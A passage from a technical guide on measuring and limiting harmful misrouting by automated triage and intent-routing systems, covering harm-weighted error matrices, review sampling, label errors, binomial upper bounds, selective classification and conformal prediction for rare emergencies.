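These checks can shut out the callers who already have the most trouble. Emma may ask people to spell a medicine's name with the phonetic alphabet, because mishearing it could lead to the wrong drug. Healthwatch Doncaster accepts the reason but notes that the burden falls mainly on people with strong local accents or names that are uncommon in English. An identity check based on a spoken postcode would have stopped the patient whose postcode Emma could not recognise, even if the request was genuine. At least one way of proving identity should therefore work without speech recognition.

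## How should routing errors be measured?

Overall accuracy is a poor measure when the most dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a phone line takes 100,000 calls, and 1% of them are emergencies. Its emergency detector catches 98% of the emergencies (its recall) and wrongly flags 3% of all other calls (its false-alarm rate).

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
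| Anything else | 2,970 | 96,030 | 99,000 |

This detector is right on 97% of calls, but one that never raised an alert would be right on 99% and would miss all 1,000 emergencies.

Only about one alert in four is real (980 of 3,950), because ordinary calls outnumber emergencies by 99 to one. If 10% of calls were emergencies, 78% of the same detector's alerts would be real. A test set with a higher share of emergencies than real traffic therefore makes alerts look more reliable than they will be in use.

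Counting harm gives a more sensible comparison. Using the earlier values of 1,000 units of harm for a missed emergency and 5 for a false alarm, the detector's errors cause 34,850 units, while never raising an alert would cause a million. Increasing recall to 99% would prevent another 10,000 units, which is worthwhile if it adds fewer than 2,000 false alarms.

To measure routing this way, a team first rates how harmful each possible error would be. It then samples live requests and has people label them. Finally, it counts the errors, weights them by harm, and reports the most dangerous ones separately.

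### Set the harms before the test

*IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) tested language models on 200 synthetic fever cases modelled on records from Nigerian health centres. For each case, the model chose between local treatment, same-day referral and immediate referral. The benchmark assigned a penalty to each error.

| What the patient needed | Treated locally | Referred same day | Referred at once |
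|---|---|---|---|
| Local treatment | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Same-day referral | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Immediate referral | 20 | 8 | 0 |

These weights are judgements, and a region with few hospital beds might weight needless referrals more heavily. A phone line's matrix also needs a row for requests that no script fits and a column for fallbacks.

*TUPLE-Bench* fixes its cost matrix before the test, so nobody can choose weights that favour a particular system after seeing the results.

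The penalty for a fallback, such as asking a question or doing nothing, can affect how systems rank more than the exact penalty for a disaster. Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, tested 28 voice systems on calls where the sound should change the action, such as a request to schedule a utility disconnection while a medical monitor beeps in the background. Errors were weighted by what was at stake, from 10 for life safety to 1 for minor inconvenience. Using weights of 5 to 1 left the ranking unchanged, but changing the fallback penalty reordered the systems in the middle. One system asked for clarification on 73% of the calls that needed protective action. It had one of the three lowest risk scores, although it chose the right action on only 9% of calls.

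The weights can also affect how much work a system may safely do. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) studied models that answer questions about medical images. Steeper weights hardly changed the ranking of the methods for estimating confidence, but on one dataset they roughly halved the share of the weighted workload that the model could handle within a 20% error limit.

### Collect real requests and label them blind

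Test requests should come from live traffic because invented ones tend to be too tidy. Arora and colleagues tested on deployed systems with up to 59 intents, some very broad, some very specific, and some with only a few examples.

The labellers should not see which workflow the system chose, since a plausible wrong answer could influence them. In *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026), three experts independently labelled 1,315 user messages without seeing the automatic labels. In most of its remaining errors, the automatic labeller confused neighbouring intents. For example, it confused new requests with changes to earlier ones in about 8 to 10% of cases.

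Labellers of phone calls should listen to the recordings. The transcripts in Mangla's test left out 35 of 36 second voices and 11 of 13 background sounds. Anyone who read only the transcript of the disconnection request would have labelled it routine.

Language models can label requests cheaply, but they may make the same mistakes as the router. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a model wrote messages to fit chosen answers, and a second pass labelled them without seeing those answers. The researchers kept only the messages whose label matched the chosen answer. They point out that this cannot remove an error that both passes make.

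### Fill in the matrix and weight it

Each labelled request goes in the row for its true intent and the column for the workflow the router chose. Let $n_i$ be the number of labelled requests with true intent $i$, and $n_{ij}$ the number of those that went to workflow $j$. With $f_i$ and $C_{ij}$ standing, as before, for the intent's share of traffic and the harm of the error, the estimated harm per request is

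$$\hat H = \sum_i f_i \sum_j \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i}\, C_{ij}$$

With this formula, a team can label extra examples of rare, critical intents without distorting the total, because $f_i$ weights each intent by its real share. The team can estimate $f_i$ from a separate random sample.

Half of the cases in Gabriel and Olawuyi's test were emergencies, far more than a typical clinic would see. The last column of this table reweights their results to an invented mix of 1% emergencies, 9% same-day referrals and 90% mild cases.

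| Model | Accuracy | Emergencies not referred at once | Harm per case in the test | Harm per case in the invented mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 0 of 100 | 0.91–1.00 | 0.46–0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 0 of 100 | 0.71–0.90 | 0.61–1.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 77 of 100 | 3.82–3.84 | 0.32–0.41 |

The harm figures come from multiplying the published counts by the cost matrix, because the averages Gabriel and Olawuyi report do not match those counts and that matrix. The harm figures are ranges because the total depends on which type of referral the mild cases wrongly received.

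In the test, Claude did less harm than the more accurate Llama 3.3. It treated only 4 of the 60 same-day cases locally, compared with 21 for Llama 3.3. In the invented mix, the model that failed to refer 77% of emergencies immediately did the least harm, because emergencies were rare and each of these errors counted as only 8 units of harm. If each counted as 100 units, that model would do more harm than Llama 3.3.

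A report should therefore give the most dangerous errors separately, as a share of the requests where they could occur. For the phone line, that figure is 20 missed emergencies out of 1,000. *ELICITED* (2026), a benchmark of medical triage conversations, defines catastrophic under-triage as rating a level 1 or 2 patient as level 4 or 5, on a five-level scale where 1 is the most urgent. It also measures how confident the models were when they made this error, because a confidence threshold cannot catch errors made with high confidence.

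The definition of a dangerous error should be broad enough to include delayed emergencies. Gabriel and Olawuyi's earlier safety score counted any response to an emergency as safe unless the model chose local treatment, so all three models scored 100%, including one that delayed 77 emergencies.

The acceptable rate can also differ by type of error. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the American College of Surgeons suggests accepting up to 5% under-triage of trauma patients, but 25 to 35% over-triage.

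### Look for silent misroutes

The 20 missed emergencies are among the 96,050 calls that raised no alert, and many of them may appear in the log as successes. A random sample of 1,000 calls would probably include none of the 20.

Reviewers can improve their chances of finding missed emergencies by listening to more of the suspicious calls. Suppose 4,000 of the calls without an alert are suspicious because they mentioned a worrying symptom, had a close second choice of script, or came from someone who soon rang back, and that these include 16 of the 20 missed emergencies. Reviewers who listen to 2,000 of them, and to 1,000 of the other 92,050, would typically find eight missed emergencies in the suspicious group and none in the rest.

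Eight out of 3,000 would suggest about 256 missed emergencies in all, which is far too many. The correct estimate weights each group $s$ by the number of calls it contains, $N_s$, divided by the number reviewed, $n_s$. If $m_s$ is the number of misses found, then

$$\hat M = \sum_s \frac{N_s}{n_s}\, m_s$$

In this example, the estimate is 8 × 2 = 16. The smaller sample would usually include none of the other four missed emergencies. Occasionally it would include one, and the estimate would jump to about 108. The method gives the right answer on average, but any single estimate needs confidence limits. Reviewing only the suspicious calls would never reveal the other four.

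Transfers and repeat contacts also help identify misroutes if the records are detailed enough. The IRS counts a chat as resolved even if it ended with a referral to another department, and the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) found that staff could not record why they referred someone to the phone line. Misroutes would be much easier to find if records used separate codes for answers and transfers and included each transfer's destination and reason.

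*Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021) linked 3.6 million calls to England's urgent-care phone line with later hospital visits. In 289,748 cases, or 11%, patients went to an emergency department after the service had advised self-care or primary care, such as a family doctor. These calls are worth reviewing, but they should not all count as misroutes, because some patients may have become more ill after the call or been unable to see their doctor.

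Comparing the route with the outcome can reveal errors that neither the caller nor the staff noticed. Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19*, followed 40,261 adults who contacted the same phone service in 2020. Within 30 days, 1,200 of them died or needed organ support, including 310 whom the service had advised to look after themselves or wait for a non-urgent assessment. Of the callers it had judged urgent, 5.6% died or needed organ support, although others may still have needed prompt care.

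Among the people who died or needed organ support, those who had contacted the service three or more times had about four times the odds of having first received non-urgent advice. But only about 145 of the 1,200 had contacted it more than once, so tracking repeat contacts would have found fewer than half of the 310 people.

Outcomes are an imperfect measure of routing accuracy. About 44% of the deaths and organ failures occurred more than a week after the first contact, so some of the advice may have been reasonable when it was given. *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage* identified 70 callers who became seriously ill or died after the ambulance service initially sent no ambulance. The researchers could not tell how many were receiving end-of-life care, which may have made an ambulance inappropriate.

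A published misrouting rate should always come with the method used to find the errors, because the method affects the rate. Nguyen and colleagues list eight ways to find triage errors, including autopsies, second reviews and malpractice claims, and note that they produce significantly different error rates.

### Check the labels

A few wrong labels can badly distort the figures for a rare intent. Suppose labellers wrongly mark one in 1,000 of the ordinary calls as an emergency. This adds 99 false emergencies to the 1,000 real ones. The detector correctly raised no alert on about 96 of them, but each now counts as a miss. Missed emergencies appear to rise from 20 to 116, and measured recall falls from 98% to 89%.

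A second person should therefore check every apparent critical error and a random sample of calls where the label and the route agree. Rechecking only the disagreements can correct errors wrongly counted against the system, but it cannot find calls where the system and the labeller made the same mistake.

Published datasets contain many doubtful labels. In *Label Errors in BANKING77*, Ying and Thomas (2022) used two automatic methods to check the 10,003 training requests in the banking dataset Banking77, and flagged 1,428 of them (14%). One request, "how many days processing new card?", was labeled as being about a contactless payment that does not work.

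When Ying and Thomas removed the flagged requests, a classifier's accuracy rose from 88.2% to 92.4%. This is weaker evidence of label errors than it seems, because one of the flagging methods used the same type of classifier. Removing the requests it flagged would probably have raised the score even if many of their labels were correct.

Automatic checks can flag correct labels and miss wrong ones. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) had people review labels flagged by software in ten popular datasets, and only 51% were wrong. If the same share of Banking77's flagged training labels were wrong, about 7% of all its training labels would be wrong. But when Northcutt and colleagues had experts check unflagged images in ImageNet, the additional errors raised the estimate of its error rate from 6% to nearly 20%.

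Labels for extracted facts have similar problems. Niu and Penn, in *Rationally Reappraising ATIS-based Dialogue Systems*, corrected the labels in a widely used set of air-travel requests, which reduced the measured error of different systems by 19 to 52%. Larson, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistencies in Crowdsourced Slot-Filling Annotations*, found six ways that paid online workers label such facts inconsistently.

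Errors may cluster where two categories are hard to tell apart. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found wrong labels on about 10.5% of a large set of scanned documents, but on 31% of those labelled as letters, mostly because of confusion with memos. A low average error rate for intent labels could likewise hide a high rate for two similar scripts.

### Score ambiguous requests by what the caller needs

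Some requests have more than one reasonable label. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (2023) gives the example of a customer who wants to talk to an agent about a retirement account. The dataset's label is "agent", but "retirement account" also fits. *How DDAIR you?* (2026) traces such cases mainly to ambiguous words and overlapping intents.

If either of two scripts would help the caller, both should count as correct. Three of the six datasets that Arora and colleagues used allow several correct intents. If the caller could mean two different things, a clarifying question should count as correct, with a small penalty for the extra time. If the caller has two needs, such as help with a tight chest and a request for tablets, the script for the urgent one should count as correct.

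A majority vote can hide a dangerous disagreement. Suppose one of three labellers hears an emergency in a call and the other two hear an order for tablets. Under a majority vote, the prescription script counts as correct and harmless. If each opinion instead counts for a third, with the harms from the phone-line example, the prescription script has an expected harm of 333 units and the emergency script about 3. Three opinions give a crude estimate of what the caller needs, but they are enough to show that the call deserves a closer look.

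*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) moved ambiguous examples in fact-checking datasets into a separate test set. A phone line could also report ambiguous requests separately, but it should still count them in the total because real callers make them.

### Correct one step at a time

A harm total doesn't show which step to fix. One way to find out is to correct a single step, run the rest of the system unchanged and compare the results. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, did this with photo-captioning software. One component lists the objects and activities in the photo, a second writes possible captions, and a third picks the best one. Paid online workers corrected each component's output.

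| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| List of objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Possible captions | 59.3% |
| Choice of caption | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected that improving the first component would help more than improving the third. Some corrections also made captions worse. In one case, the workers removed "computer" from the list because there was no computer in the picture. The second component then rated a teddy bear wearing glasses as too unlikely and produced a caption about a person instead. A test should therefore include successful cases as well as failures, to catch any damage that a correction causes.

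On a phone line, the team would replay the same calls without any correction, then with the correct route, then with the correct facts, and then with both. Tests of MedDEx, which feeds a patient's details into clinical rules, used a similar approach.

| Invented replay | Bad outcomes |
|---|---|
| Nothing corrected | 100 |
| Correct route | 60 |
| Correct facts | 80 |
| Correct route and facts | 35 |

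The remaining 35 bad outcomes come from the rules. Correcting the route prevents 40 bad outcomes if done first, but 45 if the facts are already correct, because five calls need both corrections. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses Shapley values for such interactions, averaging a step's contribution over every possible order. Here, routing accounts for 42.5 of the bad outcomes and wrong facts for 22.5. The same calculation works with units of harm instead of counts.

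The correct facts may be hard to obtain. A caller who reached the prescription script never heard the emergency script's questions, so the recording may not contain the answers. Reviewers would have to find them in medical records or ask the caller afterwards.

A language model may also succeed on a second attempt without any correction. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) account for this by replaying each failed task five times with a corrected action and five times with the original, then subtracting the original action's success rate from the corrected action's. They caution that a successful repair does not necessarily identify the earliest cause of the failure. For example, confirming a date with the caller may prevent an extraction error that began as a recognition error.

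Mangla used a related calculation to compare the effects of hearing errors and decision errors. For the four leading voice systems, perfect recognition of the important sounds would have raised the average score by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, while perfect decisions would have raised it by 0.28. The systems chose an action from a fixed menu, so many of these wrong decisions resemble misroutes. But Mangla designed the calls so that the words alone often suggested the wrong action, so the gap may be much smaller on ordinary calls.

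## What upper limit can be put on harmful misrouting?

A router that catches every emergency in a test may still miss some in use. A test can only put an upper limit on the miss rate, and that limit depends mainly on how many emergencies the test contained. To show with 95% confidence that a phone line misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies, a team needs to test it on 2,995 emergency calls with no misses. If emergencies make up 1% of calls, the team has to go through about 300,000 calls to find that many.

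### Deriving the limit

Suppose the router misses each emergency with probability $p$, independently of the others. It then catches all $n$ emergencies in a test with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 0.001, the router has a 90% chance of a clean result on 100 emergencies, so a clean result would be weak evidence. The test is large enough when that chance is at most 5%:

$$(1-0.001)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994.2$$

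The smallest whole number that satisfies this is 2,995. A router with a higher miss rate would be even less likely to pass.

If a test of $n$ cases has no misses, the same equation gives an upper limit of $p_u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives this formula for side effects in small medical trials. The result is close to $3/n$, a shortcut that drug-safety specialists use for side effects that never occurred in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. After 100 emergencies without a miss, the limit is about 3%.

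If the router misses $k$ emergencies, the upper limit is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer misses would have a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{n-j} = 0.05$$

A test needs about 4,740 emergencies to support the 1-in-1,000 limit if the detector misses one of them, and about 6,300 if it misses two. For the detector in the earlier example, which missed 20 of 1,000 emergencies, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 2.9%.

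The team has to fix the size of the test in advance. If it plans for 2,995 emergencies but extends the test to 4,742 after seeing one miss, a router that misses exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it has two chances to pass.

Good routers will often fail such a test. A router that misses 1 in 2,000 emergencies, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of handling all 2,995 without a miss. To expect a pass, a team therefore needs either a much better router than the limit requires or a larger test that allows a few misses.

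The same arithmetic applies to tests of language models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight sets of prompts used to check models for harmful output. The largest has 2,100 prompts, which is too few to put an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the rate of harmful output, even if the model produces none during the test.

Proving part of the system correct can reduce the number of tests needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) shows that if a proof covers everything except a share $w$ of the inputs, testing only that share reduces the number of tests by a factor of $1/w$. Suppose a coded rule sends every transcript with certain phrases to the emergency script, and 80% of emergency transcripts contain one of them. The team can then test only the other 20%, where a miss rate below 1 in 200 keeps the overall miss rate below 1 in 1,000. To show this, the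 team needs 598 of these emergencies without a miss. The line still has to receive about 2,990 emergencies to supply them, so the rule reduces labelling more than it reduces waiting time.

Developers can reach much lower limits where software generates the test cases. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tests models on mathematics problems built from templates, with an evaluation size of one million. Where it found no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate was 0.00053%. A clinic has no comparable way to obtain a million real emergency calls.

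### Limiting errors among routed requests

Selective classification, which lets a classifier abstain when its confidence is low, makes a limit easier to meet. For a confidence threshold $\theta$, the two quantities of interest are the share of requests the system routes, called coverage, and the error rate among those requests, called selective risk:

$$\phi = P(\text{confidence} \ge \theta) \qquad R = P(\text{wrong intent} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \theta)$$

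Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, choose $\theta$ for an already trained classifier so that $R$ stays below a target with high probability. They tested this on small pictures in ten categories, using a classifier with 93.5% accuracy. They could guarantee an error rate below 1%, with 99.9% confidence, while accepting 79% of the test pictures, and the actual error rate on those was 0.92%. With a target of 5%, the system accepted 96%.

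The binomial limit is valid for one threshold chosen in advance. If a team calculates it at 20 thresholds and keeps the most convenient one that passes, it may be picking a lucky result. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so if the 20 tests were independent, the chance that at least one limit is too low could be as high as 64%. Thresholds tested on the same calls are not independent, so the real chance is smaller, but it can still be well above 5%.

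Geifman and El-Yaniv correct for this by using a binary search and dividing the permitted 5% among its steps. They sort the labelled examples by confidence and test the middle example's confidence as a threshold. If the upper limit on the error rate at that threshold is below the target, they try a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one. For 8,000 labelled requests the search takes 13 steps, so each step gets 0.38%. A 1-in-1,000 limit on routing errors then requires about 5,560 accepted requests without an error, compared with 2,995 for a single threshold fixed in advance.

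A better correction for testing many thresholds can let a system route many more requests. In *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, Basu (2026) compared nine kinds of limit on 1,102 requests to personal assistants with eight intents, using half of the requests to set the threshold. The target was 90% confidence that at most 10% of all requests would be routed wrongly. The system could route 73.8% of the test requests when he divided the permitted failure probability among 100 thresholds, and 94.0% when he tested the thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the strictest. The fixed order makes this division unnecessary because the share of requests routed wrongly can only grow as the threshold falls, and the procedure stops at the first threshold that fails.

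Basu's system could route fewer requests at tighter targets. With the exact binomial limit and the same fixed order, it could route every request at a 10% target, 84% at 5% and 49% at 1%. On a second dataset, with only 134 requests for setting the threshold and a much less accurate classifier, it could route 5.5% at the 5% target, which was the best result without borrowing error estimates from the larger dataset. Borrowing them, the paper's main new idea, raised the share only slightly, to 6.9%.

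### From a confidence score to a set of intents

Conformal prediction returns a set of plausible intents that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to decide when a chatbot should ask a clarifying question.

The method needs a calibration set, which is a sample of labelled requests that the classifier did not train on. For each request $x_i$ with true intent $y_i$, the system calculates how badly the classifier did:

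$$s_i = 1 - p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

where $p_y(x)$ is again the classifier's probability for intent $y$. It sorts the $n$ scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score $\hat q$. For a new request, the set contains every intent that scores no worse than $\hat q$:

$$C(x) = \{\,y : 1 - p_y(x) \le \hat q\,\}$$

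Suppose the clinic has 99 calibration calls and wants 95% of sets to contain the right intent. The cutoff is then the 95th score. If that score is 0.80, the set includes every intent with a probability of at least 0.20. For the caller with a tight chest, only repeat prescriptions (0.66) and emergencies (0.24) qualify, so the system can ask which one the caller means.

The guarantee holds even if the classifier's probabilities are inaccurate, though a poor classifier produces larger sets. If the new call comes from the same source as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of falling in the lowest 95 places, in which case the set contains the right intent.

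In den Hengst and colleagues' design, the system starts the matching workflow if the set contains one intent, asks a clarifying question if it contains a few, and asks the user to rephrase or hands over to a person if it contains more than about seven. They tested it on seven datasets, including one from a Dutch bank. All the result columns in this table except the last cover only the requests the system did not reject.

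| Requests | Target | Right intent in the set | Only one intent in the set | Average options per question | Rejected as too ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, supported requests only | 99% | 99% | 97% | 2.7 | 0% |
| Banking77, with BERT | 97% | 98% | 73% | 2.8 | 4% |
| Banking77, with Dialogflow CX | 90% | 91% | 66% | 2.6 | 2% |
| Dutch bank | 90% | 91% | 25% | 3.5 | 11% |

At the Dutch bank, about two-thirds of requests would have led to a question for the customer, which is a lot for a 90% guarantee. The researchers also chose $\alpha$ using the calibration set, so strictly speaking their guarantees need a correction for that choice.

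The guarantee is an average over all requests and may not hold for those the system routes without a question. If a quarter of requests are left with only one possible intent and all the errors fall among them, up to 40% of them could go to the wrong workflow under a 90% guarantee. These errors are the most likely to become silent misroutes because the caller never sees a list of options. An operator can limit them separately with selective classification. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) combines the methods by first selecting which cases to accept and then building a set for each accepted case.

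### Limiting harm instead of errors

Conformal risk control extends the method from errors to losses of different sizes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with a setting $\lambda$ that makes the system more cautious as it increases. On the clinic line, $\lambda$ could control how readily the system includes the emergency script in the set. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the harm on calibration call $i$ at that setting, and $B$ the greatest harm any call can cause. The system uses the smallest $\lambda$ for which

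$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is now the permitted average harm per call. The extra $B$ treats the next call as if it will go as badly as possible.

If a missed emergency does 1,000 units of harm, $B$ is 1,000. The earlier detector missed 20 emergencies in 100,000 calls, so its misses did an average of 0.2 units of harm per call. To guarantee that average, a team needs at least 4,999 calibration calls, even if none of them goes wrong, because $B$ alone adds $1{,}000/(n+1)$ to the bound. With 10,000 calibration calls, the team can use a setting that misses one emergency among them.

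This guarantee is weaker than a binomial limit. About 100 of the 10,000 calls would be emergencies, and 0.2 units per call corresponds to missing 2% of them. One miss in 100 emergencies gives a binomial upper limit of 4.7%, even before any correction for choosing $\lambda$. The figures differ because conformal risk control limits the average over many possible calibration samples, while the binomial limit holds with 95% confidence for the system the team has.

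Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of a growth's pixels that a system missed in images of the gut, and repeated the test with 1,000 random splits of the data. The average share missed was 9.87%, as promised, but the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%. Part of that spread comes from the limited number of test images.

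The method also requires a loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. Missed emergencies meet this condition, but false alarms become more common with caution, so the sum of the two may rise or fall. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee can then fail almost completely. They fix this by replacing each call's loss with the largest loss it would have at the current setting or any more cautious one.

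This repair would be useless on the clinic line. The most cautious setting sends every call to the emergency script, so every ordinary call would count as a false alarm. At 5 units per false alarm, the total could never fall below 4.95 units per call. It is better to limit only the harm from missed emergencies, then measure the false alarms separately at the chosen setting. Newer theory may offer another solution. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof depends on the chosen setting being stable when the data change slightly, a condition that can hold for some losses that rise and fall.

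### When emergencies are rare

A 95% guarantee over all calls is compatible with missing every emergency. If emergencies are a share $\pi$ of calls and the permitted error rate is $\alpha$, the share of emergencies whose set contains the emergency script is at least

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\alpha}{\pi}\right)$$

as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, point out. With $\alpha$ at 5% and $\pi$ at 1%, this is zero. A limit on the error rate among routed requests has the same weakness.

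Li and colleagues show how this can happen with real patients. They used models to predict death within two years for 123 people with lung cancer, 28 of whom died in that time. The system could clear a patient without review, flag the patient as urgent, or pass the case to a clinician. The table gives results for one model with a 90% target, averaged over 200 random splits. Urgent flags count as reviews.

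| Threshold | Patients sent for review | Deaths among patients cleared, as a share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| One for everyone | 100% | 0% |
| One for everyone, after adjusting for the local death rate | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| A separate one for each outcome | 95.6% | 1.7% |

The adjustment appeared to save a great deal of work, and overall coverage fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%. But coverage of the patients who died fell from 100% to 61%. For a second model, the adjustment made almost no difference, and the system cleared about 41% of the patients who died with or without it. The study is small and uses old records, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

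Separate thresholds for each class protected the patients who died, but mainly by sending nearly everyone for review. The system calibrates each threshold using only examples of that class, so it cannot exclude a class until it has at least $1/\alpha - 1$ examples of it. That means 9 examples at a 90% target, 19 at 95% and 999 at 99.9%. Li and colleagues had about seven deaths in each calibration sample. When they enlarged the sample to include about 14 deaths, the share sent for review fell only to 85%.

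The conformal method needs 999 emergencies rather than 2,995 because its guarantee is again an average, without the 95% confidence. With exactly 999 emergencies, the threshold is the lowest emergency probability among them. One badly transcribed call could lower the threshold so far that most callers would hear an emergency question.

Other medical studies find the same pattern. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), a system met its overall target on skin images, but its prediction sets contained the right answer too rarely for melanoma and more often than necessary for ordinary moles. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) used class-wise thresholds and came close to its 90% target, but 72.7% of its prediction sets contained both possible outcomes and so didn't distinguish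 between them.

Basu also tried separate limits for each intent. Only one of the eight intents met the 10% target. It had 167 calibration examples, and the system could route 61% of its requests. Basu recommends about 120 examples per intent, but that figure comes from a looser formula than the exact binomial limit, which needs only 22 examples at the same target and confidence if none is an error. Separate limits of 10% are therefore more practical than Basu's result suggests, but a 1-in-1,000 limit still takes thousands of examples.

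*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) sets thresholds between the overall one and the class-wise ones, which gives rare classes more protection without making the sets enormous. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) guarantees the average of the classes' coverage rates, counting rare and common classes equally. With five scripts and a 95% target, the emergency script's coverage would then be at least 75%, which is much better than zero but still far too low for emergencies.

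A class-wise limit still averages over different callers. If callers with a strong accent make 5% of the emergency calls, showing that the line misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of their emergencies takes about 60,000 emergencies in total, or six million calls. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of predictions for Alzheimer's disease, restored the promised coverage for most high-risk groups, partly by pooling data, but not for the rarest, which had fewer than 20 calibration cases. For small groups of callers, a clinic will probably lack a useful statistical limit and have to rely on direct checks.

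### Unsupported requests

The intent sets above can contain only intents on the system's list, so they are always wrong for an out-of-scope request. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that coverage can fall below its target by as much as the probability that a request belongs to an unseen category. If 10% of callers wanted something new, coverage with a 95% target would be between 85% and 90%.

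The solution adds a "joker" to the set to represent any unseen category. The system includes it unless a test gives enough evidence that the request belongs to a known category. The simplest version of the test uses an idea from counting animal species. If $M_1$ categories have appeared exactly once among $n$ labelled examples, the chance that the next example belongs to a new category is roughly $M_1/n$. For example, if reviewers record what 1,000 callers wanted and 20 needs came up only once, about 2% of future calls will probably concern something not yet on the list. A clinic could use this estimate to decide whether it has listened to enough calls, even if it never builds a conformal system.

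A large set of plausible intents does not reliably show that no script fits. When den Hengst and colleagues treated rejected requests as out of scope, their standard system had an F1 score of 7 out of 100 on CLINC150. Tuning it with out-of-scope examples raised the score to 91. But the tuned settings would also lead to more and longer questions for supported requests, and they carry no guarantee for kinds of out-of-scope request that the examples don't include.

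### Changing traffic and deliberate manipulation

All these limits assume that future calls resemble the calibration calls and that the router stays the same. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which sets limits of this kind for image classifiers, states that the model, its scores and the candidate thresholds must be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration labels. That condition is hard to meet with Dialogflow, because Google Cloud warns that its scores may change at any time. A line that takes 1,000 calls a day needs about 300 days to collect 2,995 emergencies, and a software update during that time can make the earlier calls irrelevant.

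If a team knows how traffic has changed, it can reweight the calibration data. Angelopoulos and colleagues weight each example by how much more common that kind of request has become. If calls about breathing double in winter, each one in the calibration set gets twice the weight of the other calls. This works only if the words still mean the same thing. If callers start to mean something different by "the new jab", no weighting of the old calls will correct for it.

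When the change is unknown, the same paper adds a penalty to the limit. This penalty grows with the size of the change and with $B$, the greatest possible harm. If $B$ is 1,000, a change that affects one call in 1,000 adds at least 1 unit per call, five times the 0.2 units the clinic wanted to guarantee. Basu tested a simpler safety margin, which allows for a rise of one percentage point in the rate of wrongly routed requests. At the 10% target, this margin reduced the share of requests the system could route from 73.8% to 62.7%.

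A correction based on the wrong assumption can be worse than none. Li and colleagues also tried a method designed to correct for changes in how common each outcome is. With one of their models, it sent only 8% of patients for review and cleared 84.5% of those who died. A class-wise limit is safer when only the frequency of emergencies changes, because it depends only on how the router treats emergencies. It fails if the emergencies themselves change, for example when a new illness produces symptoms absent from the calibration calls.

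Someone who deliberately manipulates the system breaks the assumption, so a limit calculated from ordinary callers does not apply to them. Angelopoulos and colleagues can extend their guarantee to altered inputs by replacing each calibration loss with the worst loss over a defined set of alterations. A team could cover every one-letter typo in a message this way, but it cannot list every sentence that a determined person might try.

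## How can a system be built so that a wrong route does little harm?

Designers can make a wrong route less harmful by putting the same danger questions in every script, letting a call change scripts midway, and delaying irreversible actions. A clinic needs these measures because it can rarely test its router on enough emergencies to show that the router almost never misses one. In the harm formula, these measures lower the harms $C_{ij}$, while a better router lowers the misrouting probabilities $p_{ij}$.

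The best evidence is for questions that check for danger, and it comes from hundreds of thousands of ambulance calls, though these questions catch only some of the patients in danger. The evidence for asking callers to confirm a route is weaker, because people often agree without checking.

### Scripts that overlap

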